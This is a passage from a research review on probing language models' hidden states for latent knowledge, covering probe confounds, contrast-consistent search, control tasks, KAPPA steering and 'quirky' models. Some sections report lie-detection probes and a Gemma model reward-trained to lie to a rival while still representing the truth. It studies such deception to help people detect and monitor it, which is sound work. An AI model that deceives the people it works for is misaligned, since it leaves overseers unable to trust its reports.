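Most claims about hidden knowledge come from studies of models that write their own answers, and wrong answers often look different from right ones. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions of their logic problems instead of judging finished conclusions. Two other language models graded these conclusions and agreed on 99 to 100 percent of them. The researchers compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

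For the 4B model, the ten features predicted correctness on new data with an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading. Predictions from the hidden states scored 0.818 and 0.837, and combining the two did not improve the results. The features did better because these models often failed by writing a fragment or half a conclusion, which is easy to see without access to the model's internals. For predictions made before the answer began, four measures of the problem's difficulty were more accurate than every probe.

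The first round of this experiment used a simpler grading rule, which counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference answer. This rule accepted 15.7 percent of the answers, but only 5.5 percent passed the strict grading, so well over half of the accepted answers were not strictly correct.

Keyword labels can create a false signal of correctness. A long answer has more chances to contain the right keywords, so long answers are labeled "correct" more often. Hidden states contain information about length, and a probe trained on these labels will learn to use it. The probe will also do well on new problems if the same rule labels them. With keyword labels, the probes had an AUC of 0.856 on new data, and the ten features had an AUC of 0.870.

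Public test sets can have the same fault. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares 22 detection methods on six collections of text. It criticises popular benchmarks that put a correct and a false answer in the same prompt, because the wording alone can then reveal the label. As a control, it trains a classifier on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from the text. If this classifier does as well as a probe, the paper concludes that the probe detects patterns of phrasing.

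Unlike a word count or a measure of length, a text embedding may contain facts about the world, because the model that computes it has also learned from a great deal of text. An embedding could separate "Canberra" from "Sydney" because its model learned which is the capital. A control that uses text embeddings therefore can't rule out that the signal reflects factual knowledge. It does show that the result can be obtained without the tested model's hidden states, which is enough to undermine a claim about what that particular model knows.

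A label can also coincide with an instruction, because researchers sometimes train probes to detect lies by telling a model to be honest in some prompts and deceptive in others. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes on inserted responses that stated nothing true or false, so the model was not lying in any of them. The probes still separated the two instructions. A probe can therefore get a high AUC by detecting the instruction when the test's labels match the instructions.

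### Probes on new subjects

If a probe detects truth, it should work on subjects it was not trained on. Failure would suggest that it learned something narrower. Success is less conclusive, because length and uncertainty also correlate with correctness on many subjects.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were right on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between similar datasets, such as two sets of trivia questions, but mostly failed between dissimilar ones. Training on six datasets did not produce a probe that worked well on the seventh.

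The researchers also compared the directions the probes had learned. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the similarity was above 0.7 for the two trivia sets but below 0.5 for most pairs. When the researchers forced the probes to use only a few of the 3,584 numbers in each hidden state, most pairs of probes shared less than 15 percent of the numbers they used.

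Calling the probes "orthogonal" overstates how different they are. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 would make two probes far more similar than expected by chance. They might share a direction for truth, or one for uncertainty. Cosine similarity explained only 35 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred.

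*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have some directions that work for nearly all kinds of truth and others that work for only one. Probes transferred well between most of the domains it tested, which included definitions, logic and ethics, but failed on answers that flattered the user. A similarity measure that accounts for how hidden states vary explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer between the paper's tasks. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, which the paper takes as proof of a general direction. Joint training is weak evidence for this by itself, because such a probe can add up several narrow directions. Azizian and colleagues found that summing their separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* provides stronger evidence by removing directions from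 the hidden states, which isolated some that all the domains shared and others that belonged to a single domain.

### Negation and capability

Negation is a stricter test than a change of subject, because it reverses the truth of a sentence while keeping nearly all its words. Laubrock's probe failed this test, apparently because it detected only whether the city and the country belonged together.

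Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four for Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for the 70B version trained to follow instructions. Bao and colleagues conclude that a consistent direction for truth appears only in more capable models, and that earlier failures came from the models more than from the probes. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success. This threshold is lenient, but a probe that tracked only association would score well below 0.5.

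A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, meaning they ranked the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. This suggests that early layers represent whether the words belong together, and only later layers take account of the "not". A more capable model might do this in an earlier layer, in which case some of the failures Bao and colleagues found in weaker models could come from probing too early a layer.

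Bao and colleagues also checked that the signal came from the trained model and not from their probes. On Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, probes for one topic had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. Their probes, trained only on simple statements, also transferred to exam and trivia questions. In one test, 55.3 percent of the model's sampled answers to trivia questions were right. The probe accepted 80 percent of the answers, and 64.1 percent of those were right, so it rejected about 35 percent of the wrong answers and 7 percent of the right ones. The benefit is modest, and because the test pooled different questions, some of it could come from detecting hard questions rather than wrong answers.

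The results of Bao and colleagues conflict less with those of Azizian and colleagues than they appear to, because the two groups trained their probes on different data. Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers, where uncertainty and difficulty correlate with correctness, and that correlation may differ between biology and arithmetic. Bao and colleagues used prewritten statements, half of them deliberately false. Since the model didn't write these statements, a probe can't rely on the model's uncertainty while writing and should be more likely to learn a signal that generalizes.

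### Rewording the statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the signal itself survives rewording. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, reordered the words to imitate Yoda's speech, translated the statements into French and Spanish, or negated them. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a failure would mean that true and false statements had become harder to separate, not just that an old probe no longer fitted.

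For Llama 3.1 8B, probes on simple statements started with an AUC of at least 0.96. Their AUC fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, as measured by perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal per token). The AUC of P(True), which uses only output probabilities, fell faster. The decline was about as steep on exam questions the model had answered correctly, so a correct answer to the standard wording does not guarantee a stable signal.

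Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow knowledge tied to familiar wording. The typing errors they introduced are weaker evidence for this than their translations, because a typing error can make a name unreadable. A person who couldn't tell which city a sentence was about would also do worse, without having forgotten any geography. Translation lowered the AUC without raising the perplexity, although the machine translations may contain mistakes.

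Negation had no effect on their non-linear probe, but this does not show that the probe detected truth. If the hidden states encoded only whether the words belong together, a probe newly trained on negated statements could still easily separate true from false by learning the reversed labels. Only training a probe on plain statements and testing it on negated ones, as Bao and colleagues did, can distinguish truth from word association.

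The results on size also seem to conflict, since the signal from a non-linear probe was least stable in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. That model's hidden states are twice as long as those of the 8B model, but the probe had to fit them from the same number of statements. P(True) needs no fitting, and it became slightly more stable with size. The instability in the largest model may therefore come partly from the probe.

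### Searching for truth without labels

All these probes need labels, which bring in cues and human mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential early method that tried to do without labels. The method relies on the idea that truth has a logical structure that few other features share. If "yes" is the true answer to a question, "no" is false, and the probabilities of the two should add up to 1.

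Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It takes a hidden state for each text, then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts from one and the average of all the "No" texts from the other. This stops a probe from simply detecting the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and training minimises the average of this loss:

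loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. On its own it would allow a probe to answer 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
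| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so the method does not identify which side is true. Burns and colleagues evaluated it using whichever labelling was more accurate.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers were right 62.8 percent of the time, or 67.2 percent after the threshold between the two answers was adjusted to make them equally common. The adjustment therefore accounts for about half of the method's advantage. A probe trained with labels was right 83.7 percent of the time.

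When the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's corrected answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. Such prompts did not mislead most of the other models, so the evidence from this test comes largely from UnifiedQA.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss used in contrast-consistent search without tracking truth. The probe can instead track any property that divides questions into two groups, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. It sets p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 for the first group, and does the reverse for the second. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is 0, which is the lowest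 that any probe can reach, including one that tracks truth.

The proof leaves open whether training would ever find such a probe, or whether a linear probe could express it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by asking Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search classified the reviews no better than chance. From many random starting points, it learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Probes trained with labels still worked, so the information about the reviews was still there.

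In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the method predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. But the prompt ended by stating a verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe could have learned whether that verdict used the same word as Alice's, rather than her opinion itself.

A third version avoided repeated words. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice sorted texts by topic and answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The probes differed only in their random starting points, and almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies but were accurate on other topics.

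The consistency requirement may have contributed little, because a standard method without it made similar predictions. That method finds the direction in which the paired hidden states differ most. Both methods seem to pick up whatever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove unwanted prominent features by grouping the hidden states and normalising them before the search.

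Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more consistency rules would solve the problem, because another person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Labels can rule out many of these alternatives, but only where people know the right answers. Bao and colleagues note that their own probes may partly track what most people accept rather than what is true.

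## Whether decodable information is the model's knowledge

A probe can track truth without showing what the model knows. It may have learned the answer from its training labels rather than from the model (premise 3), or the hidden state may contain information that the model cannot use (premise 4).

### What a probe learns from its labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their probes read the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, and assigned each word in a sentence to one of 45 parts of speech. In a control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus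 its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do the real task equally well. But the probe with 1,000 units can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes grammar.

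*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. A probe must identify a word to look up its random label, and the hidden state helps it do so. Hewitt and Liang's own results fit this. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second but less selective, perhaps because the first layer makes each word easier to identify.

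Random labels are less useful for testing probes on facts. Gekhman and colleagues used different people and companies for training and testing, so a probe that had memorised random labels would score at chance on the new names. That rules out memorisation, but the probe could still have learned a general rule from its labels, such as "the most famous city is usually the wrong answer", which would also work on new countries. Random labels cannot detect such a rule, because they remove it along with the facts.

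A better control keeps the labels' relationship to the suspected cue and breaks their relationship to everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for probes of factual knowledge would shuffle the labels among answers of the same length, style and fame.

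### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that there is no real difference between a probe learning a task and a hidden state encoding it. They measure information by how much it would reduce the uncertainty of a reader with unlimited computing power. For such a reader, computing a hidden state from a sentence can lose information but never add any:

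information about the label in the hidden state ≤ information about the label in the sentence

If every sentence also has its own unique hidden state, nothing is lost and the two sides are equal.

This measure leaves out what training contributes, because an unlimited reader could match every sentence with its label without the model's help. That seems wrong for facts, since a trained model surely adds something to the words "Canberra is the capital of Australia". By this measure, even a network with random weights can contain as much information about capitals as a trained one. In practice, Bao and colleagues' probes worked on the trained model but hardly at all on one with random weights, because training had made the information easier to extract.

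Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes this into account. It allows only a chosen family of readers, such as all linear probes, and compares the best of them with and without the hidden state:

usable information = lowest average surprisal without the hidden state − lowest average surprisal with it

A reader with unlimited computing power can learn as much from an encrypted message as from the original text, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing until someone decrypts it. Computation can therefore create usable information, even though it adds nothing that a reader with unlimited computing power couldn't already learn.

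Suppose half of a set of claims are true, so that a predictor with no evidence has an average surprisal of 1 bit. If a linear probe assigns each prediction a probability of 90 percent and is right 90 percent of the time, its average surprisal is 0.47 bits, and the usable information is 0.53 bits. If an equally simple classifier that only counts words assigns each prediction a probability of 60 percent and is right 60 percent of the time, the usable information is only 0.03 bits. The model's computation has made the difference, about half a bit per claim, available to simple classifiers.

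The important comparison for premise 3 is therefore between a probe on the hidden states and an equally simple classifier on the text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which counts only the usable information added to a variable that is already available. Premise 4 depends on what information the rest of the model uses. Its later layers may not use information that a linear probe decodes easily, or may use information that no linear probe can decode.

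### Four examples against 1,600

Many studies compare a probe with the model's own answer and attribute the whole difference to unexpressed knowledge. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, also report the text baseline, which makes their results easier to interpret. They classified requests to an AI assistant by whether each needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. The table shows how often each method got all three right on 920 new requests.

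| Method | Labelled examples | All three right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked in a prompt | 4 | 68.0% |
| Classifier using word counts | 1,600 | 83.3% |
| Classifier using words and letter sequences | 1,600 | 86.0% |
| Linear probes on Llama's hidden states | 1,600 | 94.0% |

The probes beat the prompt by 26 points, but a classifier with no access to Llama also beats the prompt, by 18 points, so about 70 percent of the gap could come from having 1,600 labelled examples instead of four. The labels also follow conventions that a model could easily apply differently, such as what counts as information it already has.

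The remaining 8 points are better evidence about the hidden states. On a separate set of requests with misleading words, the probes' lead over the best text classifier grew to about 22 points. One of these requests mentioned a report called "Current Stock", which suggests that something must be looked up, but the request already contained the answer. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on one fixed prompt and does not show that the models could never express these labels.

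### Two probes on one hidden state

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the hidden state at the end of a multiple-choice prompt. The knowledge probe predicts which option is right, and the prediction probe predicts which option the model will choose. They take the difference between the knowledge probe's accuracy and the model's own accuracy as a sign that the model has knowledge it fails to use.

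These are some of their results for two models. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, and GSM8K contains school math problems. The benchmarks in the last three rows test academic or scientific knowledge.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
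| BBQ, age | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| BBQ, religion | 79.6% | +0.7 | 67.6% | +10.6 |
| GSM8K | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA | 72.3% | −0.3 | 75.7% | 0.0 |

Park and colleagues conclude that many errors come from a failure to use knowledge rather than a lack of it. But on their knowledge tests, the probe's gain ranged from −0.6 to +3.4 points and was within 0.6 points of zero in eight of ten cases. Llama got 45 percent of the science and mathematics questions wrong, yet the probe did hardly any better. If unused knowledge were a common cause of errors, the probe should have done noticeably better on these tests too.

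The gains are largest on tests where right answers follow a pattern. Many BBQ questions describe two people and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is then "undetermined". According to Park and colleagues, a model chose this option in only 13 to 27 percent of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38 to 51 percent. (They name the model as Qwen, but the accuracies they quote with these figures match their results for Llama.)

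They suggest that the model overrides what it knows because it favors definite answers. On this reading, the hidden state represents that the text does not contain enough information to answer the question, but a later step does not use this. Alternatively, the probe may have learned from thousands of labelled BBQ questions that "undetermined" is often right. The model was not given those labels and may follow a different convention, such as naming the more likely person when asked to choose.

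Shifting the scores could also produce a large gain. Suppose "undetermined" is right for half the questions, and the model gets 25 percent of those right and 95 percent of the others, for an accuracy of 60 percent. If its scores already separate the two kinds of question well, adding one constant to the score for "undetermined" might raise accuracy to 90 percent, as a new threshold did for Qwen3-0.6B on logic problems. Comparing the probe with this correction would show how much of the 29-point gain requires hidden states.

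### TruthfulQA without the questions

TruthfulQA has a similar pattern, and several studies have measured how far the answer options alone reveal the correct answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) describes a simple decision tree that could in theory get 79.6 percent right without seeing the questions. In practice it got about two thirds right. One of its rules is to pick the odd one out. For example, when a question asks whether water can be turned into wine, three options are versions of "yes" and one is "no".

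Park and colleagues used a version with four options, in which such tricks can work. Their knowledge probes scored 76 and 80 percent, close to the decision tree's theoretical figure. The comparison is rough because the sets of questions differ, but it means that the probes could reach this accuracy without knowledge of the facts.

The benchmark's creators responded with a two-option version. In *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025), they say they chose wrong answers similar to the right ones in format and length where possible. But in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to choose between the two options without the question, and it was still right 83 percent of the time.

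That 83 percent may partly reflect knowledge. The answers in TruthfulQA are often complete statements, so a model that knows water cannot become wine can reject "Yes, water can be turned into wine" without seeing the question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about earlier studies that used pretrained models. The paper's own classifier avoids this problem by using only six features of an answer's wording, including its length and the number of negations. It labelled 68.9 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most of the signal came from negation. The paper's project page reports that 25 percent of true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6 percent of false ones.

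Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether classifiers trained on TruthfulQA depend on these cues. They used 131 questions, generated by a language model and checked by hand, in which the false answer had the negation, hedging or extra length and the true answer was a plain assertion. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B was right only 26.7 percent of the time, far worse than guessing. After training on a version of TruthfulQA with most of the cues removed, it was right 45 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that a classifier built on a language model can learn stylistic cues from the benchmark's labels, but it does not show that Park and colleagues' probes did.

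A model may know the facts without having learned to recognize correct answers by their style. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built 820 commonsense questions to detect reliance on the options alone, and found no such reliance in 12 models that were also shown the question. A trained probe that uses the style shortcut will score higher than a model that does not, even when both have the same knowledge of the facts.

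The shortcut could also explain why the probe's gains differ so much between tests. On MMLU, a broad exam, Chandak and colleagues' classifier got 39 percent right from the options alone, compared with 25 percent by chance. The two models scored well above that, at 55 to 79 percent on MMLU's subject areas, so a probe has less to gain from the shortcut there. On TruthfulQA, the shortcut can score more than 20 points higher than the models.

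### KAPPA's adjustment step by step

Changing a hidden state and observing the answer can provide evidence that a probe alone cannot. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an influential early method, Li and colleagues trained probes to find directions associated with true answers, then shifted the model's activations along those directions as it wrote. The shift was the same for every question.

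Park and colleagues' method, KAPPA, calculates a different push for each question. It works in four steps:

1. Take the hidden state at the end of the prompt.
2. Calculate the knowledge probe's score for each option, and the prediction probe's score for each option.
3. Find the smallest change to the hidden state that makes the prediction probe's scores equal the knowledge probe's original scores.
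4. Put the changed state back and let the model continue, making the same kind of adjustment at each new token.

In the simplest case, there are two options and each probe gives a single margin. If w is the prediction probe's direction, the new hidden state is

h′ = h + w × (knowledge margin − prediction margin) / |w|²

Suppose the hidden state is (−1, 1.5) and a positive margin favours Canberra over Sydney. The prediction probe doubles the first number and gets −2, so the model will answer Sydney. The knowledge probe doubles the second number and gets 3, which favours Canberra. KAPPA changes the hidden state to (1.5, 1.5), which raises the prediction margin to 3 as well. In the experiments, Park and colleagues multiplied the target scores by 30 when they changed one layer and by 10 when they changed several. With a factor of 30, the first number in this example would become 45 instead of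 1.5.

The next table compares KAPPA with a fixed push, which adds the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong options. The KAPPA column shows the best of three versions, which changed one, three or six layers.

| Model and test | Original | Fixed push | KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 62.3% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama, BBQ age | 59.9% | 65.8% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
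| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen, BBQ age | 83.2% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 92.5% |

KAPPA closed 86 percent of the gap for Llama on TruthfulQA, but only 25 percent for Qwen. When Qwen had to answer without options, its accuracy rose from 41.7 to 44.2 percent on TruthfulQA, hardly changed on BBQ, and fell slightly on GSM8K.

At the ICML conference, Park and colleagues also reported the angle between the two probes' directions. In later layers it was nearly 90 degrees, about the same as for random directions, and they called this separation the structural driver of the gap. But probes with perpendicular directions can still agree. The two directions in the example above are perpendicular, yet both probes would choose the same city if the two numbers in the hidden state always rose and fell together. The probes also have the same training label whenever the model answers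 correctly, so on a test where the model is right 91 percent of the time, they should mostly agree whatever the cause of its errors.

### What a steered answer proves

KAPPA's success shows that the prediction probe's directions influence the model's choice, but it is only weak evidence of where the right answers came from. The knowledge probe calculates each answer with weights learned from labels, and KAPPA then writes that answer into the part of the hidden state that controls the choice.

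KAPPA could use verdicts from any other source in place of the knowledge probe's. Suppose a classifier given only the answer options is right 70 percent of the time. If KAPPA used the classifier's verdicts to steer a model that is right 57 percent of the time, the model's accuracy could rise towards 70 percent, although none of the improvement would come from the model's knowledge.

A fixed push is the same for every question, so it cannot supply a separate answer to each one. Any difference in its effect between questions must come from the model's own processing. But the push can still give the model a general preference learned from the labels, such as a preference for cautious answers. Right answers in TruthfulQA often deny a popular belief, and those in BBQ often decline to choose a person, so one preference could help with both. This may be why directions learned on TruthfulQA transferred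 to BBQ in Park and colleagues' experiments, although transfer between most benchmarks was weak.

Training the knowledge probe on randomly shuffled labels would not show whether it had learned facts or the benchmark's conventions, because shuffling removes both. The decisive control would apply the trained probes, unchanged, to questions where the convention points to the wrong option. In BBQ, these would be questions where the text makes clear who did what, and in TruthfulQA, questions like the 131 in the test by Namjoo and colleagues. If steering still corrected the model's errors on these questions, the convention could not be the reason. If steering mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones, the original gains more likely came from the convention in the labels.

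Removing a direction avoids the problem of giving the model an answer it didn't have, because nothing is added. If the model normally uses the knowledge probe's directions, removing them should make it fail questions it previously got right. It has to fail more of these questions than when the same number of random directions are removed, since any change to a hidden state can disrupt a model. Even then, the result would only show that the model uses the information when it answers correctly. It might not use that information on the questions it gets wrong.

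### Four standards for belief

Philosophers have proposed standards for when an internal state deserves to be called a belief or a capability. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, list four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should be right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
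- **Coherence.** It should be roughly consistent. It should give the same verdict when a sentence is reworded, the opposite verdict when the sentence is negated, and sensible verdicts on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it should work across subjects. A direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would not qualify.
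- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it decides what to output.

They reject the argument that a model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts text. That argument confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and tracking the truth helped them reproduce. Representing truth might likewise help a model predict text.

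No single requirement is enough. For example, a probe that detects what most people believe, rather than what the model knows, can still be coherent and accurate on well-established facts. Researchers also need to measure accuracy on suitable questions, starting with facts the model very probably knows, before they trust the probe's output on a disputed case. Similarly, someone interpreting a stranger's language starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, before drawing conclusions about the stranger's views on economics.

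Requiring accuracy is debatable when the aim is to find false beliefs, because a model trained on misleading text might reasonably believe many falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this in principle, but they prefer accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs help explain a model's success. They treat the requirement as a starting point and expect a method that works on true beliefs to be useful for finding false ones later.

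### A right answer that no prompt elicits

Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital no matter how the question is phrased, but a probe on its hidden states consistently ranks Canberra first. Whether the model believes Canberra is the capital depends on more than the probe's result.

The probe could meet the accuracy requirement by doing well on other capitals that the model can name. To be coherent, it should also reject "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" and accept rewordings of the true claim. To be uniform, it should work on subjects other than geography. The probes that Bao and colleagues trained on simple statements transferred to exam and trivia questions, so some probes partly meet this requirement. The directions that Park and colleagues found mostly do not meet it, because each test needed its own direction.

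The hardest requirement to meet is that the model uses the information. The information about Canberra does not determine the answer to the direct question, but it might affect other outputs. The model might correctly say which city contains Australia's Parliament House, or plan a visit to the national government that starts in Canberra. If removing the probe's direction made those answers worse, the model would be using the information for them but not for the direct question. If removing it changed nothing, the model would not be using the information, even though a researcher could decode it.

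Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a different test. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. If a direct question is enough to make the model try, a model that always answers Sydney lacks the capability to name Australia's capital, regardless of what a probe can decode. It could still have a different capability, such as recognising Canberra in a list.

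This standard also helps interpret steering results. A fixed push that works on many unrelated questions might remove something that keeps the model from attempting them, and the model would still have to find each answer itself. KAPPA uses a separate push for each question, which is closer to telling the model which option to choose. The distinction is not absolute, since a fixed push can also make the model follow a convention that happens to produce right answers.

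In practice, "no prompt" means none of the prompts that researchers tried. The probe also usually gets many more labelled examples than the model, as in the comparison by Choo and colleagues. A fairer test would train the model to answer using the probe's examples, then test both on new facts. If the trained model named Canberra, which was not in those examples, the earlier failure would look more like a problem of elicitation. If it still answered Sydney while the probe favoured Canberra, unequal training could not explain the gap.

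## Tests on models known to have the answer

To test a detection method, researchers need questions for which other evidence shows that the model has the answer. If a model says Australia's capital is Sydney however the question is phrased, nobody can check whether a probe that favours Canberra has found something the model knows. Researchers usually get the evidence they need by comparing two conditions, one in which the model answers a question correctly and one in which it answers the same question wrongly. A good method should find the correct answer in both.

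### A model with two characters

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". The errors included accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high and treating the largest city in a region as its capital. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of two-option questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

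They then trained linear probes on Alice prompts, applied them to Bob prompts, and calculated how much of the gap between wrong and right answers each probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on Alice prompts with the correct labels, and the floor is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob prompts with Bob's labels. The best type of probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between the two. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type had an AUC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75 percent of the gap. The 75 percent figure is more relevant to people who want to use a probe on questions they can't answer themselves, because they would have to train it on easier ones.

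The measure is unreliable when fine-tuning fails to teach the error. On capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and dividing by such a small difference gave the same type of probe a score of −103 percent.

Some of Bob's errors also depend on the truth. A model can hardly recognise a total whose first digit is one too high without calculating something like the true total, so a probe's ability to find the true total is unsurprising. But when the question was whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, Bob's answer depended only on whether the second sentence contained a word such as "not" or "never". The best probe still recovered 86 percent of the gap on the harder questions. This is better evidence that the models work out the correct answer even when Bob's answer doesn't require it.

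Probes on middle layers worked best, while those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers. The fine-tuning may have encouraged this pattern, since a simple way for a model to play two characters is to compute both answers and select one in the later layers.

### Truthful examples and the answer to be given

A probe on a late layer might follow Bob for another reason. On Alice prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either the truth or the model's upcoming output. Mallen and colleagues noted this ambiguity, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* isolates it with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

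Reward training produced a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to the rival every time. At the last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. It ranked nearly every pair backwards, as it would if it followed the answer the model was supposed to give. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000, which suggests that the model still represented the truth.

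A probe in this game could succeed by reading a stored copy of the prompt. In another version, a model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. There, the probe trained on both kinds of conversation performed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 at deeper layers, so it can also detect a value that the prompt does not state. But in the model that always lied, pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The truth was easy to decode, but there was no sign that the model could use it in its answer. Training the better probe requires labelled examples of the model lying, which people monitoring a model may not have.

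### False examples in the prompt

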